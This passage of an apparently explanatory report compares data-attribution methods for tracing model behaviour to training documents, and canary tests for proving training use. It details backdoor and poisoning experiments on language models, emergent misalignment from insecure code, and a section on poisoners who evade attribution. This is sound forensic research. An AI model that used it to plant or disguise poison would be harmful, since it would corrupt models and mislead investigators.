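That LDS is very good by the standard of the real results below, but the scores don't capture how A and B interact. Replacing B with C lowers the sum of scores by 0.7 whether or not A is present. The same swap lowers the measured rate by 16 percentage points when A is present and 44 when it is absent, because A and B can each produce the behaviour alone. The LDS also doesn't depend on the size of the effect. If every measured rate were a tenth as large, the ranks and therefore the LDS would be the same.

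### TracIn: following the training run

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, took a different route and credited each document with what happened when the model trained on it. One training step of size η on document z lowers the loss on an answer by approximately η times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding up these reductions over the whole run is expensive, so the practical version of their method, TracIn, uses saved checkpoints:

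score of z = Σ η_t ∇ℓ(answer; θ_t)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z; θ_t), summed over checkpoints t

TracIn needs no Hessian, and its early checkpoints can give credit to documents that the finished model has learned so well that their gradients are now small. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, notes that tracing every training step almost certainly gives two identical documents different scores, because the model trains on them at different times, whereas the checkpoint version gives them the same score. The checkpoint version is therefore the better estimate of a document's average effect over repeated runs.

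In practice, many researchers use only the last checkpoint, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), and this loses the advantage of tracking the model through training. This simplified version, GradDot, also overestimates the influence of unusual documents with very large gradients.

The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step and carries momentum from earlier steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error in a method related to TracIn that also tracks how each change affects later steps. They removed one example from one training step, finished the run and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the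 rank correlation was between 0.16 and 0.33, depending on the learning rate. A version that used AdamW's actual update rule reached 0.28 to 0.67.

Even the corrected version became less accurate with higher learning rates and with more training after the removed example. This is a problem for scoring documents that appeared early in a long pretraining run. Deng and colleagues' test is also easier than the LDS in one respect, because it changes a single step and leaves the rest of the data in place.

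### TrackStar and LoRIF: correcting and compressing gradients

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, which adjusts gradients before comparing them. It divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size, compresses the result, and applies a curvature correction that also gives less weight to whatever the queries have in common, such as a question template. Finally, it scales every gradient to length 1, so that a document can't rank first for every query just because its gradients are large.

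These changes matter because searching a real corpus is much harder than searching a small benchmark. Chang and colleagues first used TRAK to find sentences that state a given fact among 300 distracting sentences per query. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.401. When they searched all 19.6 million sentences, it fell to 0.001. They attributed the drop mainly to the lack of length scaling and to the way TRAK applies its correction to a whole example at once.

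Because of this scaling, a TrackStar score measures how closely two gradients point the same way, not how far the document moved the model, so it can't be converted into a predicted drop in the false-answer rate. TrackStar may also find documents an investigator would not expect. BM25, the keyword search formula, was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state a fact, but TrackStar's choices raised the model's probability of the answer more when the model trained on them for one more step. Many of TrackStar's top documents did not state the fact but reinforced general expectations about common names or about the type of relation in question.

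LoRIF reduces the storage that gradients need. The compressed gradient for one layer of the network is a table of numbers, and LoRIF approximates it as the product of one column and one row, or the sum of a few such products. This saves enough storage to compress the original gradient less severely. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues found that keeping 16 times as many numbers per gradient raised the LDS of LoGRA, the earlier method that LoRIF builds on, from 0.137 to 0.312. LoRIF's main limitation is that its tests on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters covered only fine-tuning data and included no comparison with retrained models.

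### STRIDE and representation methods: working from activations

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) introduced STRIDE, which avoids parameter gradients during attribution. It works with activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a text. The researchers freeze a trained model and choose many overlapping subsets of the training documents. For each subset, they train a small add-on that shifts the model's activations, and through them its predictions, as training on that subset would. They then apply each add-on and record how much the loss on the answer under investigation changes.

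Each document belongs to several subsets, so a document that matters should affect the response to each of them. STRIDE searches for the smallest set of document weights that explains all the responses, using the same kind of penalty as a datamodel. This can work with far fewer subsets than documents if only a few documents matter. In their largest setting, Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets for 11.4 million documents. They justify that number with the rule k × ln(n/k), where n is the number of documents and k is the number that matter, which gives about 617 for k = 50. For 400 equally important documents, the rule gives about 4,100, four times as many subsets as they used.

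The add-ons also only imitate the effect of retraining. Dagli and colleagues describe them as fitted to the responses of retrained models, but the procedure uses no retrained models. It trains each add-on to improve predictions on its subset of documents while leaving other predictions unchanged, which isn't the same as retraining without those documents.

Representation methods are simpler still. RepSim compares a model's activations for the training document with its activations for the answer. GTE compares the two texts using a general-purpose embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and AirRep uses an embedding trained for attribution. All of them can give a high score to a document that resembles the answer but did not influence it. Dagli and colleagues tested AirRep on models whose training data contained leaked benchmark problems. AirRep identified the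 leaked copy for 89.8% of the problems a model had memorised and 94.2% of those it had not. A method that measured the effect of training should have done better on the memorised ones.

### How accurate are the scores?

The most direct comparisons come from small language models. On GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, Li and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.394 for EK-FAC, the influence-function method described earlier. LoRIF scored 0.343, LoGRA 0.312, TrackStar 0.262, GradDot 0.058 and RepSim 0.010.

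Dagli and colleagues ran the largest pretraining comparison, with four models trained on between 2.7 and 18.2 billion tokens. They used 256 subsets and 500 test texts for each model.

| Method | What it compares | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS | Representations | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.074 |
| TF-IDF | Shared words, with rare words counting more | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
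| GTE | Text embeddings | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| LoGRA | Compressed gradients | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| AirRep (better of two versions) | Learned embeddings | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | Not feasible |
| STRIDE | Responses of activation add-ons | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |

STRIDE scores highest at every size, but all the scores are low. If predictions and outcomes roughly follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.167 means that the method puts two random subsets in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. EK-FAC's 0.394 on GPT-2 small corresponds to about 63%. The margins between methods are also uncertain. Dagli and colleagues give STRIDE's score at the largest size as 0.167 ± 0.131. They also report a score for LoGRA at that size, although they write that LoGRA could not run to completion.

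Scores for fine-tuning data vary more. Across four instruction datasets, on a model with half a billion parameters, STRIDE's LDS ranged from 0.16 to 0.40 and AirRep's from 0.15 to 0.46. The highest figures came from a dataset tested with only five subsets, too few for a dependable ranking.

For larger models, researchers can't retrain on dozens of subsets, so they generally replace the LDS with a measure that takes less compute. Chang and colleagues and Li and colleagues measure how much one more training step on the top-ranked documents raises the probability of the answer. Heo and colleagues check agreement with EK-FAC's rankings. On GPT-2, versions of their methods that agreed more with EK-FAC usually had a higher LDS too, with a correlation of 0.95 for agreement near the top of the ranking. This supports using agreement with EK-FAC in place of the LDS on GPT-2, but it can't show whether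 EK-FAC itself predicts the effects of retraining at 32 billion parameters.

### Why repeated and distracting text lowers the scores

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why such failures happen. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, which it could only have learned from the documents stating them. In one task, the model learned that a made-up function always returns a certain value. They varied the number of documents per fact and added distractors, which copied the format of the test question but described an irrelevant function.

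The experiment measured recall, the share of the N documents stating a fact that ranked among the top N. When N rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names made good search terms.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two features of the scoring. The first is that a document's score normally averages over all its tokens, although only a few carry the fact and the rest add noise. In the invented case, the false claim might take up 20 of the 1,000 tokens in a suspect document, and noise from the other 98% could obscure the evidence.

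The second is the loss. For a token that the model predicts with probability p, the usual training loss and the negative log-odds have gradients related by

∇(usual loss) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

When p is 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth the size of the other one, so the tokens that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the score. This probably helps explain why repetition does harm, since a model trained on 50 documents that make the same claim should assign that claim a higher probability.

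Yu and colleagues addressed both problems by calculating gradients from the log-odds of each token and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, GradDot's recall was 0.01 with the standard scoring. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. TRAK already uses log-odds, but its (1 − p) factor largely undoes the benefit.

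Yu and colleagues also tested the first remedy, switching to log-odds, by retraining, using an older set of factual questions. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained with eight seeds and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. At the largest removal, this remedy increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using both remedies increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference in this test, so the right number of tokens depends on the data, and investigators of a real case have no known answers to help them choose it. The experiments covered only fine-tuning and answers one token long. The researchers advise caution about using current methods when the stakes are high.

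The 400 suspect documents combine the conditions that made the methods perform worse. They repeat one claim and surround it with unrelated text, and honest pages with similar wording would act as distractors. An investigator should therefore check, token by token, whether the high scores fall on the phrase and the false claim.

### What a low LDS means for particular documents

A low linear datamodeling score (LDS) means that a method's scores predict the results of retraining poorly, so it does not clear the suspect documents. Whether the method scores those documents high or low, the result is weak evidence about whether they caused the behaviour.

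The LDS can be low even when the scores are right. A random half of the training data would nearly always contain between 180 and 220 of the 400 suspect documents. If 100 are enough to teach the model the false answer, models trained on different halves would all produce it at about the same rate, and the differences between them would be mostly noise that no method could predict. The LDS for that answer would be close to zero, even for a method that ranked all 400 documents at the top.

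Even a high LDS would not show that a method can predict the effect of removing all 400 suspect documents. LDS is measured on models trained on random halves of the data, which contain about 200 of the suspects and never come close to containing none. A method could predict the effects of small changes around 200 and still be wrong about zero. The published figures also average over hundreds of unrelated test answers, and the result for one false answer could be much better or worse.

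The dose-response series described earlier would be a more relevant test than random halves, because its corpora contain from 0 to 400 of the suspect documents. Investigators can compare the method's predictions with the false-answer rate at each dose, checking the size of each change as well as the order.

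## How well does attribution find poison that was planted on purpose?

When researchers plant the poison themselves, they can check whether an attribution method ranks the poisoned documents first. Most of them report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of documents so far that are poisoned, and recall is the share of all poisoned documents found so far. The AUPRC is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. It is 1 if every poisoned document comes first, and about equal to the poisoned share of the documents if the ranking is random. An AUPRC of 0.2 is therefore no better than chance when a fifth of the documents are poisoned, but far above chance when one in a million is.

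### A backdoor with innocent lookalikes

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that needed two cues at once. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions, each with a written explanation and an answer. In 500 poisoned examples, the prompt placed the question in a "Review Set" and included a note that a "calibration protocol" was active, and the response gave a correct explanation followed by a wrong answer. In one example, the question is whether a mug or a gorilla is a living thing, and the response explains that a mug is not alive, then answers "mug".

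Another 500 examples, called benign-trigger examples, had the same calibration note but placed the question in a "Practice Set" and kept the right answer. The other 4,000 had no note and also had the right answer. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer on 80.9% of new questions with both cues. It stayed about 94% accurate when only one cue was present.

Li and colleagues then scored all 5,000 examples with four attribution methods and four behaviour measures. The methods were TracIn, TRAK, GradSim (which compares gradients in one model) and LESS (a similar method for selecting fine-tuning data). The answer logit is the model's raw score for the wrong answer's token, and the answer margin is that token's lead over the strongest competing choice. A random ranking had an AUPRC of 0.105.

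| Behaviour measure | TracIn | GradSim | LESS | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 0.092 | 0.091 | 0.089 |
| Loss on the explanation only | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.087 |
| Answer logit | 0.872 | 0.221 | 0.183 | 0.193 |
| Answer margin | 0.782 | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.184 |

The explanation is just as correct in a poisoned example as in a clean one, so its loss gives the methods almost no help in telling them apart. The loss on the whole response averages the one poisoned token with all the clean ones. TracIn's AUPRC on that measure also varied widely across the three training seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.223, compared with 0.028 on the answer logit.

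An investigator who saw only the TRAK scores might conclude that the suspected documents did not cause the behaviour. The ranking of the methods also depends on the model. On Gemma-2-9B, TracIn scored on the answer logit reached 0.855 and TRAK at most 0.256. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the backdoor worked only 49.0% of the time, TracIn reached 0.464 and TRAK 0.450.

The choice of prompt matters as much as the choice of measure. When Li and colleagues used the same triggered prompts but scored the correct answer, TracIn's AUPRC on the answer logit fell from 0.872 to 0.061. This is worse than random, presumably because the poisoned examples had pushed the model away from the correct answer and so ranked near the bottom. When they scored the wrong answer on prompts without the trigger, the AUPRC was 0.308. Investigators therefore need both a prompt that sets off the behaviour and the bad output itself.

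### Why the innocent triggers matter

The benign-trigger examples test whether a method finds documents that teach the bad behaviour or just documents that mention the trigger. Li and colleagues counted how many of these 500 examples ranked in the top 10% under each method. A random ranking placed about 51 there. Representation similarity, which compares the model's activations for two texts, had a respectable AUPRC of 0.492 but placed about 106 there. TracIn on the answer logit placed fewer than one there on average.

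In the invented case, all 400 suspect documents contain the phrase, so a page written in good faith that mentions it, perhaps to correct the false claim, would be among them. If the attribution method responds to the phrase alone, it will give that page a high score too, and the publisher may be accused of sabotage.

### Removing what the method found

Li and colleagues also removed the 500 top-ranked examples for each method and retrained with the same seed and settings. Removing the examples TracIn ranked highest on the answer logit cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, and removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples cut it to 5.0%. The rate was 81.1% after they removed the 500 benign-trigger examples instead, and 80.5% after they removed 500 clean ones. These last two runs serve as the matched and random arms described earlier, and they rule out deletion in general as the explanation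 for the drop.

The result is good evidence that the removed group was necessary for the backdoor, but it doesn't show that every document in the group was poisoned or that no poisoned ones were left. TracIn's 500 selections included about 78 clean examples and left out about 78 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples it missed were too few to produce the backdoor in the retrained model, so the model's behaviour didn't reveal that they were still in the training data.

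Li and colleagues also removed exactly as many examples as they had planted, a number that investigators of a real case wouldn't know. Another of their results shows how chance can affect a retraining test. Of the examples that LESS ranked highest on the response loss, 11.3% were poison, hardly more than the 10.5% expected from a random choice. Yet after their removal the attack success rate averaged 62.0%, with a standard deviation of 29.4 points across three seeds. Someone who retrained with only one seed, and got a low rate, might have thought that LESS had found the poison.

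### Near-perfect detection on a different task

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, report far better results with a method called RepT. RepT builds a signature for each example from two pieces of information at one layer of the model. The first is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which reflect what the model has read. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which shows how the activations would have to change for the model to begin that response. RepT then scores each training example by how similar its signature is to that of the bad output.

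They took 5,000 general instruction examples, put the letters "TY" in front of 5% of the prompts, and changed the sentiment of the responses to those prompts. After they fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the trigger worked more than 99% of the time. RepT's AUPRC was 1.000 on all three models, while the other methods, including TracIn and LESS, scored between 0.038 and 0.113. These AUPRCs cover only the top of the ranking, so they are not strictly comparable with those for the two-cue backdoor.

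Much of the difference probably comes from the task. In the "TY" experiment, the trigger was one fixed string, and the paper describes no innocent examples that contained it. A method that picked out prompts beginning with "TY" would have done as well as RepT. The two-cue experiment removed that shortcut by varying the wording of both cues and putting the trigger in 500 innocent examples.

But the task can't fully explain the scores, because TracIn scored about 0.06 on the task that looks easier and 0.872 on the one that looks harder. The difference may come from how behaviour was measured. The gradient methods in the "TY" experiment used an average over all the tokens of a response, much like the response loss that performed badly on the science questions. A change of sentiment also has no single answer token to score.

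RepT's design has some independent support. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues started with plain representation similarity and added information about what each training example taught and about the behaviour under investigation. This raised the AUPRC from 0.100 to 0.984 on examples with corrupted answers, and from 0.102 to 0.509 on examples with mismatched explanations. But they did not test the combination on the two-cue backdoor, so it remains unclear whether RepT would also flag the harmless examples that share a trigger.

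RepT also did well on planted falsehoods, which are closer to the invented case. Li and colleagues mixed 900 general instructions with 100 examples that confused silver's chemical symbol with sodium's, and RepT's AUPRC was at least 0.988 on each model. Few of the 900 instructions were probably about silver, so the false examples would have stood out by subject alone. In a web corpus, they would be mixed with thousands of accurate pages about silver.

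### Watching the scores collapse

Tracing an observed attack back to the training data behind it predates these experiments. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites *Poison Forensics* (Shan and co-authors, 2022) among the gradient-based defences that do this, and notes that the computation needed to get a gradient for every example has limited them all. It adds that older detectors, such as those that cluster a classifier's activations, assume that the poisoned examples share a label and form a separate cluster.

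Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from a single misclassified test image. Their method does not take its influence scores at face value but looks at how they change when the link between the trigger and the wrong label is broken. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the influence of every training image on the wrong prediction, using EK-FAC.
2. Give the test image a random label, alter the picture by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and calculate all the scores again.
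3. Repeat this with several different alterations.
4. Flag the training images whose scores drop sharply nearly every time.

The researchers call the drop "influence collapse". A poisoned image supports one particular combination of trigger and label, so its score should fall whenever that combination disappears. The scores of most clean images show no clear trend, and a clean image whose score falls after one alteration usually doesn't show a fall after all of them.

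They tested it on three kinds of attack and two image collections, with 125 to 500 poisoned images among 50,000. After they removed the flagged images and retrained, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six cases. The next best methods, including plain EK-FAC, reached that level in three of the six.

The flagged sets still consisted mostly of clean images. In the hardest test, where the poison was an imperceptible pattern spread across the whole picture, Δ-Influence found all 125 poisoned images in CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, but it flagged about 4,300 images to do so, of which only 2.9% were poisoned. This may be acceptable for repairing a model, since removing about 4,000 clean images reduces accuracy only slightly, but it is useless on its own for deciding who is to blame.

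Another experiment in the same paper distinguishes the poison that was planted from the poison that caused the behaviour. In an attack called Witches' Brew, the poisoned images keep their correct labels and carry only an invisible pattern. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence flagged just 19.4% of the 500 poisoned images, yet removing the flagged set cut the attack success rate to zero. Removing the other 80.6% left it at 100%, so most of the poison apparently had no effect. The comparison is uneven, though, because at the reported precision the flagged set contained about 2,800 clean images as well as 97 poisoned ones, and the experiment had no control that removed a similar number of other images.

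Two of their smaller findings would help someone investigating a language model. Searching from a known poisoned training image, instead of from the misbehaviour, found only 8.4% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and failed to stop the attack, although it worked on CIFAR-100. Using several misclassified images together made the flags more accurate. On a larger-image dataset with 10% poison, precision rose from 49.0% with one test image to 66.7% with five, then barely changed with ten. Investigators in the invented case could collect dozens of prompts that produce the false answer and use them together.

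*Δ-Influence* did not test its method on language models. A natural way to adapt it would be to score the 400 documents against the false answer, then score them again after replacing that answer with a true one and rewording the prompt to leave out the phrase. A page that taught the false claim should lose its high score. The score of an honest page that mentions the phrase should drop much less, but that would need to be tested.

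### Bad behaviour that doesn't resemble its cause

In most of these tests, the poisoned examples look like the behaviour they cause, but emergent misalignment is an exception. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as code with security holes, the model may start giving malicious advice or acting deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming. A search for documents that resemble the bad output would not find the code.

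Reddy and colleagues tested whether they could use gradients to link misaligned responses to insecure code in the training data. They used two models that other researchers had made misaligned in this way, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They asked each model questions that did not involve code and used another AI model to pick out the clearly misaligned responses. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how well their gradients lined up with those of the responses. To save computation, they used a simplified version of LoRIF that drops the curvature correction and covers only the last four blocks of the network.

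A different measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Chance is 0.5. The reported AUC was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. Before the insecure-code training, it was 0.552 and 0.431 for the same models, so for Mistral at least, the connection appears to have come from that training.

Swapping the responses between models showed that the signal was fragile. The Mistral model still separated secure from insecure code when given Qwen's misaligned responses, with an AUC of 0.832. The Qwen model given Mistral's responses had an AUC of 0.247, which means that the secure examples usually scored higher than the insecure ones. An investigator using that combination would have blamed the secure examples.

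This test also differs from a real search in that half of the scored examples were the insecure ones responsible for the behaviour. The models had trained on these, while the secure examples came from a separate dataset made for comparison. Some of the difference in scores might therefore reflect whether the model had seen an example before, rather than what the example taught it. Scoring the insecure examples against harmless ones from the same training set would settle this.

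Reddy and colleagues ran a removal experiment on Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples with no planted poison, but did not remove any insecure code and retrain. They deleted the 20% of examples whose gradients aligned most closely with unsafe responses and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. The success rate of a standard automated jailbreak fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. When they deleted 40% for Llama, the rate was 39%, about where it had started, so the lower-ranked examples apparently included some that helped keep the model safe.

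### A test in pretraining

All the language-model tests so far used fine-tuning data. Sindlinger and colleagues worked with pretraining. As described earlier, they compared models trained with and without the sentences that had a particular feature. They calculated influence scores only for the test questions that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong.

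Checking by retraining first is worth copying, because it made a large difference in a test on facts. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as the capital of a country, for which the two names appeared together in at least ten sentences. The full model had learned about 660 of them. After they removed the supporting sentences and retrained, only 261 of those facts disappeared. Some facts appeared for the first time, because removing the sentences about Warsaw, for example, stopped the model from confusing it with other capitals. For the facts that survived, a high influence score on the removed sentences would have looked like proof that the model knew the fact because of them, although retraining had shown that it could learn the fact without them.

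They measured success by the precision of the ten highest-ranked sentences, after subtracting each sentence's influence on the wrong version of a test item from its influence on the correct one. The best method for each construction reached these figures on the largest model:

| Feature | Share of the top ten sentences that contain it |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar constructions | Up to 86% |
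| Word order in questions | Up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
| Matching "himself" and "herself" to the subject | Up to 30% |
| Facts, in a corpus of openly licensed text | Up to 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | Up to 26% |

K-FAC was the most reliable method overall, while TrackStar was slightly better for facts. GradSim was the weakest throughout.

Sindlinger and colleagues also ran BM25, the keyword search formula, as a baseline. It was right every time for "himself" and "herself", since the correct and incorrect versions differ in exactly the word it needs to search for. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and was worse on everything else. It failed on facts partly because of the set-up. If the true sentence is "Paris is in France" and the false one is "Paris is in Germany", subtracting the second search from the first leaves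 a search for "France" alone. When they searched with only the true sentence, BM25 improved substantially. In the invented case, a search for the phrase finds all 400 documents with very little computation, so an influence method has to be able to tell the false pages from the honest ones among them.

### What the wrong hits look like

Sindlinger and colleagues sorted K-FAC's top ten sentences for Wikipedia facts by content. Only 19% mentioned both names in a fact. Another 66% mentioned just one. For example, a question about the capital of France led to sentences that mentioned only Paris. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date (the categories overlap). The researchers trace this to the scaling of every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight. A smaller number of sentences stated the same relation about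 something else, such as the capital of Germany.

The wrong hits on grammar were more defensible, because some were wrong only by the researchers' definition and may have influenced the model. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" lacks the word "himself" but may still teach a model something about matching pronouns to their subjects. A high score on a page that never mentions the false claim is therefore hard to interpret, because the page may have helped to teach the claim indirectly or may only share a name with it.

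Sindlinger and colleagues used small models, with only one seed for each size. They scored only a sample of 5 million sentences, which included the relevant ones. They list "unwarranted blame" among the risks of using such scores.

### A poisoner who expects the test

The poisoners in all these experiments made no attempt to evade attribution methods. They repeated a format, reused a trigger or left a distinctive pattern because the experiment needed an attack that worked. A real attacker may know about attribution methods and try to avoid leaving such patterns.

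Each method depends on some regularity in the poison. RepT needs poisoned examples to resemble one another at a particular point in the model, Δ-Influence needs the scores to collapse when the trigger is separated from the label, and a keyword search needs shared words. An attacker who knows which regularity investigators rely on can try to avoid it. This may weaken the attack, but published detection rates don't show how much, because they come from tests in which the attacker didn't try to avoid detection. An attacker might also try to make other people's documents look responsible. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a document wasn't responsible when the suspected attacker is competent, and a high score is most reliable when retraining confirms it.

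An attacker can evade attribution more easily than removal and retraining. However an attribution method scores the poisoned documents, the behaviour should weaken when investigators remove enough of them and retrain the model. But investigators have to find the documents first, which is harder if the attacker spreads the cause across many documents.

### 400 documents among ten billion

The 10 trillion tokens in the invented case are about 10 billion documents, if the average document is as long as a suspect one. The poison planted in the experiments was far more concentrated than in this case.

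| Experiment | Guilty items | Share of the items scored |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 6,000 of 12,000 | 50% |
| Two-cue backdoor | 500 of 5,000 | 10% |
| "TY" backdoor | 250 of 5,000 | 5% |
| Imperceptible pattern, CIFAR-100 | 125 of 50,000 | 0.25% |
| Rarest facts in the pretraining test | About 10 of 5 million | 0.0002% |
| Invented case | 400 of 10 billion | 0.000004% |

The facts are the closest to the invented case, and influence methods did worst on them. At most about a third of the top ten sentences contained the fact, even though the relevant sentences were about fifty times more common than the suspect documents.

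In the best result for the two-cue backdoor, TracIn's top 10% contained 84.3% of the poisoned examples and 1.7% of the clean ones. At those rates, a search of the invented corpus would flag about 337 of the 400 suspects and about 174 million clean documents. For even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the search could flag no more than one clean document in 30 million. An experiment with 4,500 clean examples can't measure an error rate that small.

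Investigators who already have a suspect set have an easier task, because they can skip ranking the whole corpus and check only whether the 400 documents score higher than comparable clean ones. At the rates above, a poisoned example was about 48 times as likely as a clean one to land in the top 10%, so a score in that range would be some evidence that a single document was poisoned. But investigators can't multiply that ratio across all 400 documents as if each score were independent evidence. The documents share a phrase and a claim, so whatever skews one score will probably skew the others.

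That figure also comes from fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, where one in ten was poisoned and the model saw each of them twice. In pretraining on 10 trillion tokens, the gradient of any one document contributes much less to the model, and the 48 could shrink towards 1. An attacker may not need more poisoned documents for a larger corpus, but an attribution method has to rank them above more innocent documents.

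## What can canary comparisons show?

Attribution methods must pick out poisoned documents from many more harmless ones. A canary test avoids that search because the person who planted the random string already knows what to look for.

### The rank test

The test has five steps:

1. Define a large set of candidate strings, such as all nine-digit numbers.
2. Draw one at random and put it in the documents before a developer collects them.
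3. After training, measure the probability that the model gives to the drawn string.
4. Do the same for strings that nobody drew. Scoring a billion numbers would take too long, but a random sample of 999 is enough.
5. Rank all 1,000 strings from most to least probable.

If the model did not train on the canary, nothing distinguishes the drawn string from the other 999, so it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. A rank of 1 therefore gives p = 0.001.

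Researchers often convert the rank into a number called exposure. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, gives the formula for a canary compared with n unplanted strings:

exposure = log₂(n) − log₂(rank)

With 999 unplanted strings, a rank of 1 gives log₂(999) − log₂(1), or about 10 bits.

| Rank among 1,000 strings | p-value | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |
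| 10 | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.3 bits |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1.0 bit |

Each extra bit of exposure halves the p-value. A model that learned nothing about its canaries would still give them an average exposure of about 1.44, and a quarter of them would score above 2, so a small positive exposure is not evidence of training. Jagielski therefore recommends comparing exposures with what random guessing would produce. The maximum exposure depends on the number of comparison strings. For example, a rank of 1 among a million gives about 20 bits. Exposure uses only the rank, so it doesn't show by how much the canary came first.

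### Why ordinary membership inference is not proof

Most suspicious documents contain no canary. Investigators might instead try membership inference, but Zhang and colleagues reject it as proof because nobody can measure its false-positive rate (how often it wrongly flags a model that did not train on the text). Measuring that rate would require retraining the model without the text, which outsiders cannot do because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure.

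The usual shortcut for estimating a test's false-positive rate is to run the test on other documents that the one available model certainly did not train on. Zhang and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose that models trained without a particular document have a loss of 0 on it half the time, by luck, and a loss of 1 otherwise, and always have a loss of 1 on all other documents. A test that flags a document as training data when the loss is below 0.5 would never give a false alarm on the other documents, but its false-positive rate for the document in question would be 50%.

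Finding comparable documents is also difficult. Texts published after the model's training ended may mention later events, and the model may assign them lower probability for that reason alone. Investigators can choose texts from just before and just after the end of data collection, but the developer may have copied the site they came from months earlier. An author could compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, but the published version differs in quality from a draft, and other websites may have quoted it.

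Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, measured how weak the signal can be even when researchers know which texts a model trained on. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on texts from five collections, then tried to identify those texts using eight methods that query the model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the methods identified 4% to 6% of the training texts on average. The best method, which compares the model with a second one, identified 12% to 20%. When they trained on paraphrases instead, the average fell to 2% or 3%, although the models retained the content. A developer who rewrites web pages before training could therefore weaken the test without removing a false claim.

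### How a random draw solves the problem

The rank test needs no models trained without the canary. In any one model, at most k of the candidate strings can occupy the top k ranks. If someone drew the canary uniformly at random from a set X, and the model did not depend on that draw, the chance that the canary is among those k is at most

false-positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of candidates. This holds for every possible model, however strange its preferences. A model may happen to give one nine-digit number an unusually high probability, but it is very unlikely that the planter drew that number.

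The canary has to be drawn uniformly at random, and publishing it must not affect anything else in the training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second condition by supposing that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because many people wrote about the books after they came out. A meaningless string hidden in a page's code avoids this problem, because people are unlikely to read or discuss it.

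Besides random canaries, Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of proof that a model trained on certain data:

- **Watermarked text.** The owner uses a random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and publishes text that slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of it tends to favour them too. According to work that Zhang and colleagues cite, a statistical test can detect this when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark.
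- **Verbatim extraction**, in which a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long and unpredictable passage. The chance of a false alarm is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. This assumes that all the continuations were about equally likely beforehand.

Extraction is the only option for documents that nobody marked in advance. In the invented case, the model might complete a suspect document word for word, which would be good evidence that it trained on that text.

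### How often a canary has to appear

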